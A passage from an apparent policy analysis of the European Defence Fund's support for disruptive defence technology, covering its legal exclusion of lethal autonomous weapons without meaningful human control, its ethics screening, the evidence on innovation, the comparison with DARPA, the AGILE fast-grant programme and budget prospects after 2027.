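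Good proposals that fail for lack of money may still get other EU-backed funding. Almost all high-quality EDF proposals now receive a STEP Seal, a label that gives access to such funding but doesn't guarantee it.

### Which autonomous weapons the EDF may not fund

Article 10(6) of the Regulation excludes products and technologies that international law prohibits. It also excludes the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans.

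A project falls under this second exclusion only if all these conditions apply. A lethal weapon that uses AI to find targets remains eligible if a person can meaningfully control which targets it attacks. A fully automatic gun that shoots only at drones or missiles also remains eligible, because it doesn't strike humans. AI for navigation, surveillance or planning falls outside the exclusion because it is not a weapon. The article also expressly allows early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

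As an early warning system, EARSHOT would be eligible. It would remain eligible if the team connected its microphones to a gun that fires at drones without human approval. The project would become ineligible if the system used the sound to locate the drones' pilots and attacked them automatically, with no way for a person to control the choice of target.

The boundary is less clear in other cases. The Regulation doesn't define meaningful human control, so it's unclear whether an operator with three seconds to stop an attack has it. The word "possibility" suggests that a weapon could qualify if it has a mode with human control, even if an army could later switch that mode off. It is also debatable whether an autonomous missile aimed at a crewed tank carries out a strike against humans.

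### The ethics check

Every applicant first fills in a questionnaire about the ethical issues in its project. The Commission then screens proposals with the help of independent experts, who can clear a project, clear it with conditions, or withhold clearance, which sends the proposal to a full ethics assessment.

According to the European Commission's evaluation, 142 proposals from the 2021–2023 calls were screened, and six of them (about 4%) then had an ethics assessment. The number screened is well below the number submitted and close to the number of projects funded, so the Commission probably screens only proposals in line for a grant.

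The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a coalition of peace groups, argues that the self-assessment is a formality and that the whole process is opaque. Applicants have a reason to play down problems, since a frank answer could delay or end their project. For example, an AI team might describe its software as decision support and not mention that a customer could connect it to a weapon.

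The Commission says the questionnaire is only the first step, and that its own staff and outside experts make the decision. That answers part of the objection, because applicants don't clear themselves. But the experts still depend heavily on what applicants tell them, and the 4% figure doesn't show how strict they are. It could mean that most projects raise few serious issues, or that the screening misses them.

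ENAAT's complaint about secrecy has more support. The evaluation doesn't identify the six projects, describe what was wrong with them or give the outcome of the assessments. It also omits the number of proposals that received only conditional clearance. The Commission classifies its evaluation reports until it informs the applicants, and treats the independent observers' reports as sensitive. Some secrecy is hard to avoid in weapons research, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the experts apply a term such as "meaningful human control" to an actual AI project.

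## Does the envelope produce real innovation?

The published evidence doesn't yet show whether the disruptive technologies envelope has produced real innovation. No EDF project had finished when the Commission published its interim evaluation in June 2025, and the Commission's best examples of EU-funded technology in use came from outside the envelope. Critics call the EDF slow, cautious and too far removed from the armed forces that would buy its results. The EU has responded with AGILE, a €115 million programme of fast grants for small firms, and the Commission wants to merge the EDF into a much larger fund from 2028.

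### What the interim evaluation could measure

The European Commission consulted about 330 organisations for the evaluation. It received around 100 questionnaire replies and 35 position papers, held 20 meetings and workshops, and also used programme data and an economic model. Many of these organisations had an interest in a favourable evaluation, since companies and research institutes receive the grants and governments choose the topics.

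The first projects started in early 2023, so by July 2024, the cut-off for most of the data, they had run for about a year and a half and had few results to measure. The Regulation's performance indicators have no starting values or targets, so the Commission compared the EDF with its two smaller predecessors or with its own first year. It also asked participants about patents, but nobody answered that question. The lack of answers doesn't count against the projects, because companies usually apply for patents towards the end of a project or later, and in defence they may prefer secrecy.

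The Commission's Joint Research Centre produced the economic model. The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025), which summarises the evaluation, puts the projected gain at no more than 0.025% of EU GDP in 2030, or about €2.95 billion, plus 32,413 jobs. This gain comes from higher private investment and productivity across the whole fund. Such a projection can't show whether a quantum sensor works, or whether money for sensors does more good than money for tanks.

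The Commission's favourable assessments also concern the EDF as a whole. It estimated that spending on joint defence research in the EU had risen from about €250 million in 2022 to €580 million in 2025, and it expected EDF projects to build more than 50 prototypes. For the disruptive calls, it reported that there were 13 projects, gave their fields and budget, and noted strong competition for grants. Those details do not show whether any of the 13 technologies worked.

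Evidence since then has added little. In April 2026, Fiott (2026) found in a piece for the Brussels research centre CSDS that public data didn't show how successful each project had been or what stage it had reached. A three-year project that started in early 2023 should have ended by then. In *EDF 2.0*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Taylor (2026) reports that officials and researchers know of several projects with significant results, but that security classification keeps them within specialist circles. They may be right, but outsiders can't check. The Commission's final evaluation is due in 2031.

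### The case in the EDF's favour

Companies and researchers told the European Commission that EU funding lets them attempt riskier work than they could at national level. A small firm that had to cover half of a €3 million project could lose €1.5 million if the idea failed. The EDF can fund research in full, in which case the firm would mainly lose time. But full funding is available for cautious projects as well as bold ones, so the amount of risk depends on which proposals the evaluators choose. Ordinary EDF research gets the same funding rate.

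The EDF has also attracted small firms, which make up 43% of participants and receive about 20% of the money. Most of them take part through thematic calls, so these figures cover much more than the envelope. The non-thematic calls supported 48 projects in the first three rounds and brought in companies new to defence, but a newcomer doesn't necessarily bring a new idea. For example, a software company that writes a standard interface for a large contractor counts as a new participant.

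Follow-on funding also counts in the EDF's favour. At least 20 of the 44 projects from the earlier development programme continued under the EDF. (The Commission calls this more than half, although 20 of 44 is 45%.) Within the envelope, THEMA continued the railgun work of PILUM. Large defence companies want the Commission to treat continuation as a measure of success. The Commission warns against making it the main measure, because complex systems often need several rounds of research before they are ready for development. Continuation is also weak evidence because the EU pays both times, whereas a defence ministry that buys the product with its own money gives a more independent judgement.

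The most impressive examples come from Ukraine. Ukrainian forces use the ground vehicle from the iMUGS project to clear minefields, evacuate casualties and carry supplies, and they use surveillance and threat-recognition software from AI4DEF. Both projects began under an earlier EU programme, and the envelope doesn't pay for iMUGS's successor, iMUGS2, either. iMUGS was meant to add autonomy to an existing vehicle, so the vehicle's use in Ukraine doesn't by itself show that soldiers rely on the autonomy the EU paid for.

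In a clearer case of purchase, Belgium and the Netherlands have ordered 12 minehunting ships that carry unmanned systems developed with help from two EU-funded projects, MIRICLE and E=MCM. Neither project is among the known disruptive ones. These cases show that EU money can help produce equipment that armed forces want, including AI, but they don't show that reserving a share of it for disruptive technology was necessary.

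### Is there enough money for AI and autonomy?

In *Adapting, not copying*, a brief for the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, Lappas argues that the EDF favours familiar weapons. He cites a Financial Times report, based on Commission data, that €400 million had gone to innovative capabilities such as drones and AI, against €1.5 billion for "legacy" equipment.

The contrast is striking, but the two amounts add up to only €1.9 billion of the €5.4 billion the EDF had committed by early 2025. The result also depends on how one classifies mixed projects, because a new tank with automated target recognition could count as either. The figures concern the whole EDF, so they don't show that the envelope is too small. A larger envelope might not help AI much, since most of its calls so far have been for other technologies.

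Still, the envelope is tiny compared with total European defence research. *From spending to strength* (2026), a brief from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, puts member states' defence research and development at €17 billion in 2025, about 4% of their defence budgets. The United States spent $142 billion, or 16%. According to Fiott, the EDF awarded €46 million for disruptive technologies in the 2025 round. That is about 0.3% of member states' own research and development spending. The Commission and member states could have nearly doubled the EDF's disruptive spending without exceeding the legal ceiling.

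### Yearly calls and 27 governments

Taylor blames part of the EDF's slowness on annual budgeting. The Commission can publish an indicative plan for later years but can't make a binding promise to fund the next stage of a project. A start-up that finishes a successful study may therefore have to wait for a suitable call, which may never come, and then find partners and compete again.

SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, makes a similar complaint in *European Defence Fund (EDF)*, written about three years into the programme. It says that yearly programmes are hard to plan around and that the paperwork is hardest for small firms, whose staff must handle long applications, contract talks and projects that often last more than three years. It also says that some companies get information about future calls earlier than others. SOFF represents companies that want EDF money, so we should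 expect it to ask for easier access. But according to *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, a briefing by Clapp for the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament also wants faster and more flexible funding, especially for disruptive technologies. The 2026 reforms answer part of this criticism by shortening applications and allowing multi-year programmes, but it's too early to see their effect.

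Critics also complain that the EDF must satisfy many governments. Lappas argues that the committee of member states favours broad participation and national industries over efficiency. He notes that only two of the 33 topics in 2025 were open to any subject. Taylor compares the EDF to a sprinkler because it spreads fairly small grants across many projects and countries instead of concentrating on a few important capabilities.

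The spread of money has other possible explanations. Clapp reports that an expert at the Robert Schuman Foundation has suggested three reasons why countries with small defence industries, such as Cyprus and Slovenia, lead some projects. The Commission may want to increase competition, build new centres of industry, or keep governments happy. The first two could help innovation. The third may also matter, because governments are the customers and a fund that ignored their wishes might produce clever technology that nobody buys. The committee also has less influence over the ideas in the open disruptive call.

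### Who buys the result?

The gap between research and purchase is the best-documented weakness. Industry representatives told the European Commission that no EU-funded defence project had all its national co-financing in place when the grant was signed. Some still lacked it years after starting. Governments usually need a joint agreement before they can pay. Negotiating one often takes more than two years, partly because they must settle who may use the resulting intellectual property.

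This problem grows as projects reach the prototype stage, where the EU pays a smaller share of the costs. The share of project costs not covered by the EU rose from 12% in the 2021 round to 29% in the 2023 round. Governments sign letters of intent for development projects, but the letters don't commit them to buy anything. SOFF reported that the letters had not yet led to purchases.

The Commission's survey was more positive. Half of the member states that replied said they were already buying results from the EDF or its predecessors, or would probably do so soon. The other half said it was too early to tell. The question combined three programmes and mixed actual purchases with likely ones, so the answers don't show how many sales the EDF itself has led to.

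Disruptive research projects don't face the co-financing problem until they need a prototype. A team with a quantum sensor working in the laboratory then has to persuade governments to co-finance the prototype, and those governments may not have followed the research.

Lappas recommends learning from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology with military uses. It has funded 450 prototypes, and a successful one can move to a purchase contract without another competition. The Pentagon has bought $1.7 billion worth of the results. The nearest European equivalent, the European Defence Agency's innovation hub, has no budget of its own and produced three contracts in 2023 and 2024. But the American office can't support a company for long if the military doesn't buy straight away.

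### The comparison with DARPA

Taylor writes that some European officials first saw the EDF as a possible counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA works very differently from the EDF. It hires programme managers, usually from universities or industry, for three to five years. A manager starts with a capability that doesn't exist yet, works back to the research it requires, assembles teams and funds them quickly. The manager then checks each team's progress against set benchmarks and can increase its funding or end it.

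To develop a way for submarines to navigate without satellites, a DARPA manager could start five teams on different sensors, drop the three weakest after a year and give their money to the other two. The EDF chooses among proposals before the work starts, then signs a separate grant with each winning group for an agreed plan. If one group's sensor fails, no single manager can move the rest of its grant to a more promising rival. The EDF's technological challenges come a little closer to DARPA's method, but the envelope doesn't pay for them.

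The critics infer the EDF's caution mainly from its structure. Fiott blames risk aversion and a "bean-counting" desire to avoid paying for failures, but his data cover spending and participation, not failed projects. Those who consider DARPA superior usually cite its successes, including GPS and the internet. DARPA dates from 1958, has a budget of about $4 billion a year, and belongs to the defence ministry that buys many of its inventions. A fund whose first projects started in 2023 could not yet have a comparable list of successes, even with identical rules.

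There is still good reason to think that the EDF takes fewer risks. Its evaluators reward a convincing work plan, which is harder to write for an idea that may fail. The open disruptive call's shift towards quicker products in 2026 is further evidence of this.

Lappas doesn't expect member states to accept a full European DARPA. He suggests hiring independent programme managers for EUDIS, the EDF's innovation scheme, and letting them select and guide its projects. The EU already gives scientists this kind of freedom at the European Research Council, whose independent council writes its work programme. The amended Article 6 of the EDF Regulation would probably let the Commission and member states try part of this idea without a new law.

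### Judging long-term research by the speed of war

Ukrainian engineers work with front-line units and can field a change within weeks, while an EDF applicant may wait more than a year for a grant. Defenders of the EDF say this is the wrong comparison. SOFF notes that defence research and development takes five to 30 years, and a think tank told the Commission that the EDF is a long-term programme and should stay one. Other EU programmes deal with urgent needs such as ammunition. Taylor warns against sacrificing research for speed and doubts that an alliance such as NATO could copy the improvisation that war has forced on Ukraine. Fiott adds that a project can be useful without producing a weapon, for example by developing ideas and getting companies used to working together.

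The reply is convincing for subjects such as quantum navigation, because nobody can build a reliable system in four months and a fund that demanded one would stop funding the underlying physics research. It is much weaker for AI and drones, where EUISS describes innovation cycles of months or weeks. A system trained to recognise the drones of 2026 may be of little use in 2028 unless the team can retrain it quickly. The EU therefore needs long-term funding for some technologies and fast funding for others, and it has now created a separate programme for the fast funding.

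### AGILE, the fast-grant programme

The Commission proposed AGILE in March 2026. Parliament approved it on 6 October by 536 votes to 101 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026), and the Council adopted it six days later. The Commission proposed running the programme for the calendar year 2027, according to the European Parliament. Şeker expects the first call in early 2027 (*AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek*, 2026).

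The targets below come from the European Commission (2026).

| | EDF open disruptive call, 2026 | AGILE |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €27 million | €115 million |
| Applicants | At least two organisations from two countries | Single small firms |
| Number of projects | About nine at the maximum grant | 20 to 30 |
| Time to grant | About 13 months at the EDF's recent speed | Target of four months |
| Intended result | Technology at laboratory level or above, but no full prototype | Products with the armed forces in one to three years |

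With 20 to 30 projects, AGILE grants would average about €4–6 million. AGILE's budget is twice what the EDF set aside for all disruptive calls in 2026.

AGILE copies most of the EDF's definition of disruptive technology but adds that the product or technology must be expected to be "fully exploitable" by the end of the project, as the law firm Vinge notes. Drone software that works in tests could qualify, but early research on a new type of quantum sensor probably could not. AGILE therefore addresses the complaint about speed but leaves the riskiest research to the EDF.

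AGILE may also help with the lack of buyers. Şeker reports plans to simplify the purchase of AGILE products and to link small firms with large defence companies, and governments can help set the problems that applicants must solve. But simpler purchasing doesn't oblige any ministry to buy. The four-month target is also untested, since the first call hasn't opened.

### What happens after 2027

For the 2028–2034 budget, the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would absorb the EDF. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase to tackle EU's critical energy and defence* (2026) describes the fund as a merger of 14 existing programmes, with a budget of €234.3 billion. Taylor puts it at €410 billion, apparently because he includes civilian research programmes. He supports closer links between programmes but fears that the new structure could separate research and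 disruptive innovation from development and production, after the EDF brought them together. That could make it even harder for a team to turn a laboratory result into a prototype.

It is unclear whether the new fund would keep a reserved share for disruptive technology. The 4–8% rule covers only the EDF's 2021–2027 budget, so its successor would need a new rule. A 4% minimum would guarantee €400 million for every €10 billion of defence research and development, which is more than the highest estimate of today's seven-year floor. Without a minimum, disruptive projects would have to compete with tanks and warships for money. The EDF's spending on disruptive technology has stayed so close to the minimum that the rule may well have secured money for these projects that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

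The size of the budget is also unsettled. The Commission asked for €131 billion for resilience, security, defence and space, but EUISS reports that talks now point to about €92 billion. Neither total shows how much would go to defence research. In November 2026 Parliament's industry committee backed a larger competitiveness fund of €264.35 billion and new support for defence research. That month, European Council President António Costa's draft cut the Commission's overall budget proposal by 10%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). Parliament's lead negotiators rejected the draft as too small, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). In the current budget, governments cut the Commission's request for the EDF from €11.45 billion to €7.01 billion, by Taylor's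 figures.
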